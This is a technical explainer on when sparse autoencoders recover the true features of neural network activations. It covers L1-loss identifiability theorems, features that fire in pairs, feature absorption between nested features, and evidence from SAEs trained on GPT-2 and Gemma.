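### When the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 loss

The results for the L1 loss are weaker. They give conditions under which the true dictionary, or one very close to it, is a local minimum.

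*Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) studies the limit as λ approaches zero, where each code must reconstruct its input exactly and the best dictionary is the one with the smallest total L1. It assumes that there are as many features as dimensions and that each feature fires independently with probability p, at a strength drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. If the features overlap little enough, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum given enough inputs. The number of inputs needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

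*Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) shows that for two features with cosine similarity μ, each active with probability p, the true dictionary is a local minimum if |μ| < 1 − p and is not one if |μ| > 1 − p. If each feature fires on 5% of inputs, the two can be as little as about 18° apart. Less overlap is allowed when more features are active at once. If 100 features all have the same positive cosine similarity with each other, that similarity can be as high as 0.43 with five active per input, but must be below 0.18 with 20 active.

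Features at right angles satisfy Wu and Yu's condition for any p below 1. This is consistent with the swap inequality, whose threshold for f₁ approaches 100% as λ approaches zero.

Wu and Yu tested their calculated boundary on ten features in ten dimensions. They started an existing dictionary-learning algorithm at the true dictionary and measured how far its solution moved away. The results closely matched the boundary. But their theorem, like that of Gribonval and Schnass, does not cover superposition, in which features outnumber dimensions.

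Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, analysed the case closest to an SAE. They used the same loss as here, with a positive λ, and allowed more features than dimensions, noise, and some inputs unrelated to the planted features. They proved that there is a local minimum near the true dictionary, at a distance at most proportional to λ. Their main conditions are:

- Each input contains k features, and every set of k is equally likely.
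- The absolute cosine similarities between any feature and any k others add up to at most 0.25.
- λ is at most a quarter of the smallest strength at which a feature fires.
- The noise is small relative to λ.

The last two conditions bound λ from below and above, because noise requires a larger λ but a larger λ allows the minimum to lie further from the true dictionary.

The proof also needs very large dictionaries. Suppose the planted features form two sets, each with as many features as there are dimensions, and the features within each set are at right angles to one another. Even with a single active feature per input, the theorem's conditions then require more than 20,000 dimensions, whereas language models typically have a few thousand. The conditions also limit how far features can outnumber dimensions, but Gribonval and colleagues suspect that this limit comes from their method of proof.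 The other constants may be stricter than necessary too.

The theorem also assumes that a feature's strength is negative as often as it is positive. When two features fire together, the input is then as likely to resemble f₁ − f₂ as f₁ + f₂. Turning a latent from f₂ towards f₁ improves its fit to f₁ + f₂ but worsens its fit to f₁ − f₂, and the two effects cancel. SAE features normally fire only positively, so this cancellation doesn't happen and the tilt calculated above remains. The theorem is therefore somewhat too favourable to the true dictionary when applied to SAEs.

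### Local minima, global minima and the encoder

A local minimum near the true dictionary does not rule out a better dictionary far away, and SAEs start training from random weights rather than from the true dictionary. Gribonval and his co-authors wrote in an earlier draft, *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012), that it "remains challenging" to extend their local results to global ones because the problem is not convex.

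Gribonval and Schnass generated 1,000 two-dimensional inputs from two nearly perpendicular features, each active 70% of the time, and plotted the L1 cost for every pair of latent directions. The only minima were the true features, in either order. They then varied the overlap and the firing rate p, with 100 random data sets for each setting. Errors were very rare when the features were sparse and overlapped by less than 1 − p. They hoped to prove this for any number of dimensions, which would mean that any reasonable descent method finds the true features. Their evidence covers only two features whose strengths can be negative.

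All these theorems assume exact coding. If the features are orthogonal and their activations are never negative, a true dictionary that has the lowest loss under exact coding also has the lowest loss in an SAE. This is because a one-layer encoder can produce the best code for the true dictionary, and limiting the encoder can only raise the loss of other dictionaries. The argument fails when features overlap, because the encoder then raises the true dictionary's loss too.

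*Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* gives a partial result for overlapping features. If the encoder's weights are close enough to the planted directions and its biases are suitable, a single ReLU layer identifies which features are active with high probability, though its estimates of their strengths may be wrong. The paper also proves that, as the dictionary grows, the average gradient of the reconstruction error becomes negligible near the true dictionary. The true dictionary is therefore almost a stationary point, but it could be a minimum, a saddle point or part of a flat region. The autoencoder has no sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. In the paper's simulations, only one or two features were active on each input.

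### Correlated features

The main theorems for the L1 loss assume that features fire independently or that every group of a given size is equally likely. Levine points out that the features of real networks tend to fire together, so the classical theory does not cover them.

The swap inequality does not assume that features are independent, so it gives a partial answer for correlated features. At λ = 0.1, the merged latent has the lower loss whenever f₁ is active on more than about 80% of the inputs that contain f₂, even if f₁ is rare overall. But this result covers only one rival and assumes two orthogonal features with fixed strengths.

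Levine lists the general question as open problem MAIS-03. The problem is to determine, for noisy activations and correlated features, when every minimizer of the L1 loss recovers the true directions and when it instead merges features that fire together. The answer should depend on the largest overlap between features, the sparsity, the number of inputs and the correlations. If features fire only positively and there is no decoder bias, "recovers" has to mean recovery to within a small angle because of the tilt. The problem places no limit on the encoder, so even a complete solution would not settle what happens when a one-layer encoder has to produce the codes.

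## Features that always arrive in pairs

The swap inequality covers two features and a merged latent that replaces one of them. Till's argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* adds a third feature, which the SAE may drop entirely to free a latent for a combination of the other two.

In Till's example, an SAE has three latents for three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often fire together in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. The true dictionary has one latent per feature. An alternative dictionary has one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and one for both together, which leaves none for feature 3.

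If the features are at right angles and fire at strength 1, we can compare the two dictionaries using the earlier one-feature and two-feature losses. At λ = 0.1, the rival's loss is 0.054 lower whenever features 1 and 2 fire together. Whenever feature 3 fires, the rival misses it completely, and its loss is 0.405 higher (0.5 instead of 0.095). The rival therefore has the lower loss overall if the pair occurs more than about 7.5 times as often as feature 3. This can happen even with independent features. If features 1 and 2 each fire on 20% of inputs, they fire together on 4%, so the rival has the lower loss if feature 3 fires on fewer than about 0.5% of inputs.

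The threshold depends heavily on λ. The pair has to be about 84 times as common as feature 3 at λ = 0.01, but the required ratio is less than 2 at λ = 0.3. Till expected a smaller penalty to recover the rare feature but make the codes less sparse, and doubted that any value of λ would avoid both problems.

### Two groups of two features

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument on data in which no feature ever fires alone. Their data had two groups of two features, x₁ and x₂ in one group and y₁ and y₂ in the other. Every input had exactly one feature from each group, much as an object might have one colour and one shape. The four pairs were equally common, and strengths were uniform between 0 and 1. The two strengths on an input were always equal in one version of the data and independent in the other.

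They first trained a small network to compress the four features into two numbers and rebuild the features from them, then trained the SAEs on those two numbers. The network placed x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions, which works because they never fire together. It did the same with y₁ and y₂, at right angles to the first two, so the four planted directions form a cross in the plane.

Anders and colleagues trained five SAEs from different seeds at λ = 0.3 on data whose features had equal strengths. The SAE with the lowest loss learned combinations such as x₂ with y₁, and only one of the five found any true features. Changing the learning rate and varying λ from 0.01 to 1 did not solve the problem.

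When the paired features had independent strengths, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. Some runs with a high learning rate and a small λ found the true features, but other seeds found combinations with a lower loss. This suggests that the failure comes from the training objective, and we can check this by calculating the loss of the true features and of the combinations.

### The true axes against the diagonals

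Let the activation be (u, v), with the x features along the horizontal axis and the y features along the vertical one. When λ is small, nearly all the loss again comes from the L1 penalty, so we can compare the dictionaries by the total activation each needs to reconstruct (u, v) exactly.

With the true latents, the activations sum to |u| + |v|. The combined latents point along the four diagonals. If u is larger than v and both are positive, the upper-right latent has activation (u + v)/√2 and the lower-right one has (u − v)/√2, which sum to √2·u. In general, the activations of the diagonal latents sum to √2 times the larger of |u| and |v|.

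If both strengths equal A, the activations sum to 2A with the true latents and √2·A with the diagonals, which average 1.00 and 0.71. If the strengths are independent, the diagonals' activations sum to √2 times the larger strength. The larger strength is 2/3 on average, so this sum averages 0.943, compared with 1.00 for the true latents. The diagonals have the lower loss in both cases.

A one-layer encoder can produce both codes exactly by projecting the activation onto each latent's direction and setting negative results to zero. The code that uses the true features therefore gives a higher loss than the other code in a real SAE, as it does under exact coding.

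With independent strengths, the difference in loss is small, about 0.0006 per input at λ = 0.01, which may be why some runs with a small penalty stayed at the true features. With equal strengths, the diagonals have a much larger advantage, yet the SAEs learned them less cleanly. Anders and colleagues called this strange, and the loss does not explain it. In a comment on their post, Till pointed out that the optimal latents for equal strengths lie exactly on the diagonals and that very few runs came close. The other runs failed in two ways, because the wrong dictionary had a lower loss than the true features and training did not reach that dictionary either.

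The result for independent strengths holds only for L1. When strengths are independent, both dictionaries use two latents on almost every input, so a small L0 penalty hardly distinguishes them. A TopK SAE with k = 2 can reach zero loss with either.

### When features sometimes fire alone

If the features always fire in pairs, the pairs are arguably the real features, so Anders and colleagues also trained SAEs on data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. Reconstructing a single feature of strength g takes a total activation of g with the true latents and √2·g with the diagonal latents, because two diagonal latents have to be combined. The average total activations are as follows.

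| Inputs | True latents | Diagonal latents |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| Pair, equal strengths | 1.000 | 0.707 |
| Pair, independent strengths | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| 75% one feature, 25% pairs with independent strengths | 0.625 | 0.766 |

With independent strengths, the diagonals have a lower loss than the true dictionary only if pairs make up more than about 78% of inputs. With equal strengths, the threshold is about 41%. When pairs make up 25% of inputs, the true dictionary has the lower loss in both cases.

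SAEs trained on this mixture found true features more often, but at some settings even the lowest-loss SAE contained combinations. At 25% pairs, the L1 penalty is lower for the true features than for the combinations, so the remaining combinations suggest an optimization failure. Anders and colleagues instead attributed the combinations to the L1 penalty.

This calculation ignores shrinkage and assumes that the small network's directions form a perfect cross with arms of equal length. Shrinkage doesn't change the result at moderate penalties. Anders and colleagues divided each squared error by the squared length of the input. With that loss and λ = 0.3, the diagonals have a loss of at least 0.211 even with the best possible codes, while the true latents reach 0.188 without shrinkage. At λ = 1, this bound doesn't show which loss is lower.

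It is not obvious why training got stuck. In the idealized plane, rotating all four diagonal latents together towards the axes lowers the penalty at every step, so the full set of diagonals is not a local minimum. The runs that kept combinations probably ended in less regular arrangements. Till suspected that an SAE with so few parameters easily gets stuck in local minima. Evan Anders replied that, in preliminary results, larger dictionaries trained on more features seemed to have less trouble.

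### More features and wider dictionaries

Two groups of two features are a special case, because there are as many pairs as features. With m features in each group, an SAE needs 2m latents to have one for every feature and m² to have one for every pair. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. With six latents, an SAE can represent a blue square as "blue" plus "square". With nine, it can have a latent for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one latent is active on each input.

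With 100 features in each group, there are 200 features and 10,000 pairs. An SAE with 200 latents could give only 2% of the pairs their own latent, and doing so would leave none for individual features. Anders and colleagues therefore expected SAEs to recover the true features when m is large. But they asked what would happen if two particular features nearly always fired together, because that pair would stay common however many other pairs there were.

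The colour and shape example assumes that the two features fire in a fixed proportion. If their strengths vary independently and all six directions are at right angles to each other, a single "blue square" latent can't reconstruct every blue square. Till expected a wider SAE to use its extra latents to represent the same combination in several proportions. In the experiment by Anders and colleagues, four diagonals were enough for any proportion only because the features in each group pointed in opposite directions.

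A spare latent can lower the loss even when features don't fire in fixed proportions, as they did in the earlier example of a spare merged latent, where every feature fired at strength 1. Suppose coding is exact and latents f₁ and f₂ are both active on an input, and let r be the part of the input that the reconstruction misses. At the best code, r has a projection of exactly λ onto each active latent. If the projection were larger, increasing that latent's activation would lower the error by more than it raised the penalty, and if it were smaller, decreasing the activation would lower the loss.

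By the same reasoning, a new latent of length 1 lowers the loss if the projection of r onto it exceeds λ. For a latent that points along f₁ + f₂, this projection is 2λ divided by the length of f₁ + f₂. Unless f₁ and f₂ point in the same direction, that length is less than 2, so the projection exceeds λ. On other inputs, exact coding can leave the new latent at zero, so adding it never raises the loss there.

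The argument holds for any strengths and any overlap between the features. So under exact coding, a dictionary that contains the true features and unused spare latents does not minimize the L1 loss if any two features ever fire together, as independent features do. But the improvement from a merged latent can be small. For two independent features at right angles that each fire on 20% of inputs at strength 1, it reduces their combined loss by about 6% at λ = 0.1.

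### Do trained SAEs use spare latents this way?

*Broken Latents* (2024) describes an experiment that trained an SAE with eight latents on almost the same data. The data had four independent features at right angles in 20 dimensions, each firing on 20% of inputs at strength 1. The SAE learned all four features. Of its four spare latents, two died, one duplicated an existing latent, and one learned the combination of features 0 and 1. When those two features fired together, only the combined latent was active.

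The argument predicts the combined latent. But there are six possible pairs, and the SAE could have lowered its loss further by using the other three spare latents for combinations too. Training stopped short of the minimum, so the dictionary stayed closer to the planted one.

When the encoder and decoder had to share the same weights, the SAE learned the four true features and all four spare latents died. As before, the SAE can use a combined latent alone on a pair only if the f₁ latent's encoder has a negative weight on f₂. With shared weights, the f₁ latent projects the input onto f₁ itself, so it stays on when f₂ is also present, and a combined latent no longer helps.

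Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found little sign of combined latents in a similar test. They planted 10, 50 or 100 independent features in 50 dimensions, each firing on 20% of inputs, and trained L1 SAEs with up to 100 latents. They then compared the latents active on a pair of features with those active on each feature alone. The overlap scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1.0, whereas the two sets would hardly overlap if the SAE had a separate latent for each pair.

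The case with 10 features is the most informative because they form only 45 pairs, so an SAE with 100 latents has enough for every feature and every pair. Even so, pairs mostly activated the latents for their individual features. With 100 features, a typical training input contained about 20 active features, so pairs almost never appeared on their own during training, and the test provides little evidence about how the SAEs behave on typical inputs.

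Together, the two experiments suggest that training leaves much of the possible gain from spare latents unused, at least for independent features.

### Breaking down the latents of large SAEs

Leask and colleagues looked for combined latents by training eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of the moved latents improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAE had missed something. Others mostly repeated what the smaller SAE already represented, and some of these closely resembled several of its latents at once, as a combination would.

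To test this, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

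The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. Leask and colleagues concluded that the sparsity penalty often leads large SAEs to learn combinations instead of basic features, and that simply making SAEs larger is unlikely to yield a single correct set of features.

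The meta-SAE results fit the spare-latent argument, but they don't show that the Einstein latent is wrong. GPT-2 may well have its own feature for Einstein, with a direction that overlaps those for scientists and Germany, and a meta-SAE would break down that direction in the same way. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) turns the method into a training penalty on latents that are easy to break down, but grants that representing Einstein may still be a good use of a latent.

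Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about large SAEs. They trained SAEs on two text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. In their theory, small SAEs combine features for lack of space and larger ones separate them. But many directions should also persist if the spare-latent argument is right, because an SAE still needs the individual latents when features fire alone. The persistence of old latents therefore doesn't show whether the new ones are combinations.

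### Whether the data determine the true features

A reader of the experiment by Anders and colleagues objected that the SAE's training data contain no information about the original directions. The diagonals could have generated the same activations, so on this view an SAE that finds four diagonals has succeeded. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raises a related problem. If a model represents red and blue squares and circles, an SAE with four latents will learn the four coloured shapes even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

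Evan Anders accepted the objection for the case where the strengths are equal, agreeing that the true features of those data were not the intended ones. When the strengths are independent, he still considered the diagonals a failure, because researchers want SAEs to find the underlying features. Averaging two diagonals recovers an original feature in the toy data, but he doubted that this would be so easy in a language model. If an SAE has latents for the word "the" in three different contexts, it is unclear how to recover a feature for "the" itself. He also concluded that data with two such groups were probably not the best way to study the problem.

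The objection is right about equal strengths. Every activation then lies on a diagonal, and a single diagonal latent can reconstruct it, so nothing in the activations favours the axes. With independent strengths, however, the activations evenly fill a square whose sides are parallel to the axes. If the diagonals had been the independent features, the square would be turned by 45°. A method that looks for statistically independent directions could therefore recover the axes. The L1 loss prefers the diagonals because the corners of the square, the points farthest from the centre, lie on them. (Another commenter argued that the SAE finds the diagonals because they are the directions of greatest variance, but in both versions the variance is the same in every direction.)

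The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues does not cover either version of the experiment. Equal strengths do not vary enough to satisfy it, and four directions in a plane overlap too much to meet its other conditions.

The Apollo post instead proposes that a model's true features are the ones its later layers use. By that standard, the axes are the true features in both versions of the experiment, because the small network's output layer rebuilds x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ by projecting the two hidden numbers onto each feature's direction. An SAE trained only on those two numbers has no access to the output layer, so its loss cannot reflect how that layer uses them.

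## A specific feature that fires only with a general one

In the pairs just discussed, neither feature fired without a partner. In language, the dependence often runs in only one direction. Chanin and colleagues use the example of a feature for the word "short" and a feature for words that start with S. Whenever the first fires, so does the second, but the second also fires on "snake" and "seven". Such features are called nested, and the general one is the parent of the specific one, its child.

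An SAE can represent "short" with two latents, one for the word and one for its first letter, S. It can also use a single latent that points along the sum of the two features and leave the S latent silent on that word. Chanin and colleagues call the second solution feature absorption, because the word's latent absorbs the letter's direction. Someone inspecting the S latent could easily miss the absorption, because the latent still fires on many other words that start with S.

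The swap inequality for independent features suggests that the solution with a merged latent has the lower loss here. The merged latent raised the loss only on inputs where f₂ fired alone, and a nested child feature never fires alone.

### The toy experiment

Chanin and colleagues tested this case with the same four features they used in their experiment on independent features. The features are at right angles to each other and fire at strength 1. The general feature (the parent) still fired on 25% of inputs and the specific one (the child) on 5%, but the child now fired only when the parent did. The other two features stayed independent.

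The SAE had four latents, and the two for the independent features were entirely correct. The parent's latent had the right decoder direction, but its encoder had a negative weight on the child, so the latent fired only when the parent was present without the child. The child's latent fired exactly when the child was present, but its decoder direction was the sum of the parent and child directions.

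Whether the child counts as recovered therefore depends on the test. Its latent is an equal mix of two perpendicular features, so its cosine similarity with the child feature is about 0.71, which passes a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.95. A test based only on when latents fire would count the child as recovered but not the parent.

### A path from the true features to absorption

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. Let f₁ be the parent and f₂ the child, at right angles and both firing at strength 1. The proof describes a family of SAEs that depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

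- The parent's latent has encoder weights f₁ − δf₂ and decoder column f₁.
- The child's latent has encoder weights f₂ and decoder column f₂ + δf₁.

There are no biases. At δ = 0 this is the true solution, and at δ = 1 it is full absorption.

Only two kinds of input need checking. When the parent fires alone, the input is f₁, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. When both features fire, the input is f₁ + f₂, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂. The error is therefore zero for every δ, while the activations on a joint input sum to 2 − δ. Increasing δ from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the L1 penalty without adding reconstruction error.

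This calculation is flawed because it lets the child's decoder column, f₂ + δf₁, get longer. Its length is √(1 + δ²), which grows from 1 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Longer columns allow smaller activations, so part of the drop in total activation comes from the rescaling that the fixed column length is supposed to rule out. If we shorten the column to length 1, the child's activation has to rise to √(1 + δ²), and the activations on a joint input sum to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²).

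| δ | Sum of activations in the proof | Sum with columns of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The sum still falls at every step, so the conclusion holds, but the total saving on a joint input is 0.59 instead of 1. In the experiment, the parent fires alone on 20% of inputs and both features fire on 5%. At these rates, absorption lowers the pair's mean L1 from 0.300 to 0.271 (the proof's version gives 0.250) and its mean L0 from 0.30 to 0.25.

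Including shrinkage, which the proof omits, doesn't change the result. On an input where both features fire, with λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.190 for the true dictionary and 0.136 for the merged latent, as in the earlier two-feature example. The merged latent lowers the pair's average loss over all inputs by about 9%.

With the L1 coefficient of 0.00003 that Chanin and colleagues used, the reduction in loss is less than a millionth per input. Training still converged to the lower-loss solution, presumably because no term in the loss opposes it.

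The path depends on the encoder being free to give the parent's latent a negative weight on the child. An SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights lacks this freedom, as with the spare latents earlier. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between encoder and decoder could help researchers detect absorption, although it might have other causes.

### The best dictionary for two nested features

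Along this path, the loss starts to fall as soon as δ moves away from zero, which proves that the true dictionary is not a minimum. The proof doesn't establish that full absorption is the minimum, because the path covers only one family of SAEs, and a dictionary outside that family might have a lower loss than either end of the path.

Plascencia reports a stronger result for two features, proved in the MAIS (Math for AI Safety) repository, Levine's public collection of open problems and research agendas. Under exact coding, the globally optimal dictionary has one latent along the parent direction and one along the joint direction, which is full absorption.

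When strengths are fixed and there is no decoder bias, a short argument gives the same answer. Take any input x and any code, and let y be the reconstruction. Every column has length 1, so the activations must sum to at least the length of y, just as a route made of several straight stretches is at least as long as the direct line. The loss is therefore at least ½‖x − y‖² + λ‖y‖. If x is longer than λ, the lowest possible value of this expression is

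λ‖x‖ − λ²/2

The SAE reaches it when y points along x and is shorter than x by λ, which requires using a latent that points exactly along x.

With two nested features there are only two kinds of nonzero input, f₁ and f₁ + f₂, and the absorbed dictionary has a latent along each. This dictionary reaches the lowest possible loss on every input, and any other dictionary with two latents has a higher loss on at least one kind. A one-layer encoder can produce the required codes if the parent's latent has weights f₁ − f₂ and bias −λ, and the child's has weights (√2 − λ)f₂ and no bias. So absorption is the global minimum of both the SAE's own loss and the loss under exact coding.

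This is an objective failure in the strict sense, and one reason why later designs, such as Matryoshka SAEs, change the loss itself.

The argument extends to a parent with many children, provided that no two children fire together. Words meet this condition, because a token can't be both "short" and "snake". If the SAE has one latent for the letter S and one for each of a hundred S words, the dictionary with the lowest loss has one latent along "starts with S" and a hundred others, each along the sum of "starts with S" and one word's feature. The letter's latent then fires only on S words that have no latent of their own, so it never fires if every S word has one.

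That extreme case resembles feature splitting, in which a larger SAE learns several narrow latents in place of a smaller SAE's broad one. Dorrell cites a latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as plain characters) that split into narrower latents, such as one for digits in base64 and another for letters. Even if the language model had a general base64 feature, an SAE would tend to split it, so the splitting is only weak evidence that the model lacks one.

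When strengths are fixed, absorption is arguably not a mistake. The activations would be identical if the planted features were f₁ and f₁ + f₂ and never fired together, so an SAE trained on activations alone can't distinguish the two cases, as with the equal-strength pairs in the previous section. This argument is much weaker when strengths vary, because joint inputs then spread out between the two planted directions instead of lying on one line.

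### When strengths vary

Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with some variation in the parent's strength. The table gives the activations for four sample inputs.

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. A single latent can represent only one ratio of parent to child, so the parent's latent makes up the difference by firing weakly. If the child's latent has a column of length 1 and its activation of 1.27 supplies one full unit of the child, it must also supply about 0.78 units of the parent, which is the amount it has absorbed. The parent's latent then adds 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90, as in the table. At 0.75 it adds nothing, because the reconstruction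 already contains slightly too much of the parent and a latent cannot subtract.

That limit determines how far absorption goes. The child's latent can safely absorb only as much of the parent as is nearly always present when the child fires, because absorbing more causes errors whenever the parent is weak.

The optimal amount of absorption is much smaller if the parent can be arbitrarily weak. Suppose that the two strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 on joint inputs, and that the parent's latent is fixed at f₁. Under exact coding, the loss is lowest when the child's latent is turned towards the parent by about 10° at λ = 0.01 and 3° at λ = 0.001. For small penalties, the angle is roughly proportional to the square root of λ. The true dictionary still doesn't minimize the loss, but it comes close when the penalty is small enough. Full absorption requires the parent to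 be reliably strong whenever the child is present, which seems plausible for a word and its first letter.

Dorrell derives a more general result without assuming anything about how the data arose. In any local optimum of the L1 loss under exact coding, no latent fires only while another is active. If one did, we could turn its column slightly towards the other latent's direction and reduce the other latent's activation to compensate. There is always some activation to reduce, because the other latent is active whenever the first one fires. The sum of activations would then fall, as it does at the start of the δ path.

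The exact condition is easy to check for two latents. The check uses each latent's activations, centred on their mean and rescaled so that an inactive latent has the value −1. Minus the cosine between the two latents must lie within the range of values that the child's latent takes on inputs where the parent's latent is off. The planted features fail this condition. The child is always off when the parent is off, so its only value is −1 and the cosine would have to be 1, but features at right angles have a cosine of 0. In the absorbed solution, the child's latent often fires while the parent's is off. At the experiment's firing rates, its values on those inputs range from −1 to 19, which includes the required −0.71.

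The result also fits the partial absorption in the table. In the experiment, the parent's latent stops firing once the parent is weak enough. If it had stayed on for every joint input, however weakly, the child's latent would still have fired only alongside it, and more absorption would have lowered the loss.

Dorrell tested whether SAEs trained on real networks meet the conditions. They did on their training data, but increasingly failed to on data from more distant sources. Researchers should therefore not expect a trained SAE to contain a parent latent that fires every time its child does, even if the network has such a feature.

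### When the child sometimes fires alone

Chanin and colleagues also tested a child that fired with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%, and again found partial absorption. When both features fired, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 and the child's 1.05, which implies that the child's latent had turned about 18° towards the parent.

The loss doesn't explain such a large turn. The tilt formula for two features that sometimes fire separately gives a best angle of less than 0.1° at the stated penalty. When the child fires alone, the turned latent misses about a tenth of the child feature's squared length, and this error far outweighs the reduction in the penalty when both features fire. A much larger penalty, about λ = 0.02, could make 18° the best angle. But it would also have shrunk the parent's activation to about 0.98 when the parent fired alone, and the actual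 activation was 1.00.

The true dictionary seems to have had the lower loss in this run, which would make the result an optimization failure. In the strictly nested case, the absorbed dictionary had the lower loss. The trained SAEs have a similar pattern of weights in both cases, so the two failures can be distinguished only by comparing the dictionaries' losses.

### L0 penalties and limits on active latents

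Absorption doesn't depend on the L1 penalty. Under an L0 penalty, merging the two features again halves the loss on an input where both fire. At the experiment's firing rates, the pair's mean penalty falls by a sixth, more than under L1.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, so which dictionary has the lower loss depends on k. If k is large enough to include every active feature, the true dictionary reconstructs every input exactly. The absorbed dictionary matches it when feature strengths are fixed, but when they vary, the absorbed dictionary can't exactly reconstruct inputs where the parent is weak and the child is strong. If k is too small for some inputs, absorption frees a place for another feature and can lower the error. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE, using 12 planted features because such SAEs are hard to train on only four.

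Peng and colleagues prove a more favourable theorem for this kind of SAE. They limit the number of latents active on each input to the maximum number of features that can be active, and consider dictionaries that minimize reconstruction error alone. Under their assumptions, sufficiently large dictionaries recover both parents and children. This doesn't conflict with the results above, which all concern a loss that penalizes each activation. They stress that the limit has to be chosen appropriately, but nobody knows how many features are active in a real model.

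### A parent latent that replaces its children

*HiPACE* uses "absorption" for a different event, in which one latent for the parent replaces the latents for the children. Its example is a family such as fruit, with the children apple, banana and pear. Each child is a shared direction v plus an individual part of size α, and the individual parts are at right angles to v and to each other. The parent exists only as this shared direction, so it never fires alone.

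Suppose k children fire together. The comparison under an L0 penalty appeared earlier: separate latents have a loss of λk, and a single latent along v has a loss of λ + α²k, because it misses all k individual parts. Setting the two equal gives the threshold

λc = α²k/(k − 1)

Above λc, the parent latent has the lower loss. (*HiPACE* omits the factor of ½ from the error, so its λ is twice the λ used here.) With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.375 for three, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of active children grows. There is no threshold for a single active child, because both strategies then use one latent and only the child's own latent reconstructs the input exactly.

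This is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe. In their case, the child's latent remains and the parent's stops firing, with no loss of accuracy. In *HiPACE*, the parent's latent remains and the reconstruction loses the children's details. *HiPACE*'s separate latents each contain the parent's direction, so if v were a planted feature in its own right, Chanin and colleagues would call that solution absorbed. *HiPACE* notes that earlier work uses the term in several senses and that results for one sense don't easily carry over to another.

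The threshold also comes from comparing only two ways of coding an input. *HiPACE* considers one kind of mixture, a parent latent together with latents for some of the individual parts, and shows that it never beats both pure strategies. But other options do beat both. With two active children, a latent along their sum reconstructs the input exactly and adds only λ to the loss, so it beats both strategies at any λ if the SAE has a spare latent.

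Even the children's own latents can achieve a lower loss than the formula gives, because *HiPACE* requires all k of them to be active. With two active children and α = 0.5, a single child's latent with its activation raised to 1.8 leaves an error of 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the parent latent, and the penalty is the same. A similar calculation works for any α. When two children fire, the dictionary of children therefore has a lower loss than the parent latent at every λ, once both have their best codes. Using one child's latent works less well for three or more children. At α = 0.5 and k = 3, it leaves an error of 1.3, compared with 0.75 for the parent latent.

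*HiPACE* tests the threshold on 30 combinations of family size and α², each with 20,000 inputs on which every child fires with 30% probability. For each combination, it computes both losses on every input and finds the λ at which the parent latent gives the lower loss on half of the inputs with at least two active children. This λ was within about 5% of the prediction in all 30 combinations. This is a weaker confirmation than it seems, because the test uses the same two losses as the derivation. It mainly shows that the formula still works when the number of active children varies and k is set to the most common number.

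*HiPACE* tested the threshold more independently by training TopK SAEs on 16 combinations, using the limit on active latents in place of the penalty. In 12 of them, the switch between the two kinds of dictionary came within one step of the predicted limit. The other four all had families of 16 children, and their SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the individual parts. The threshold is therefore a fair guide to when training merges a family in these data, but it doesn't identify the dictionary with the lowest loss.

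### Signs of absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had released. They used first letters in place of planted features because the first letter of every word is known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations along one direction. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did.

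In one SAE from layer 3, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

They then checked whether the model uses this contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters when asked which letter "short" begins with. When they removed the S direction from the latent before setting it to zero, the effect was no longer significant. The latent for "short" was therefore supplying the model's information about the first letter, as absorption predicts.

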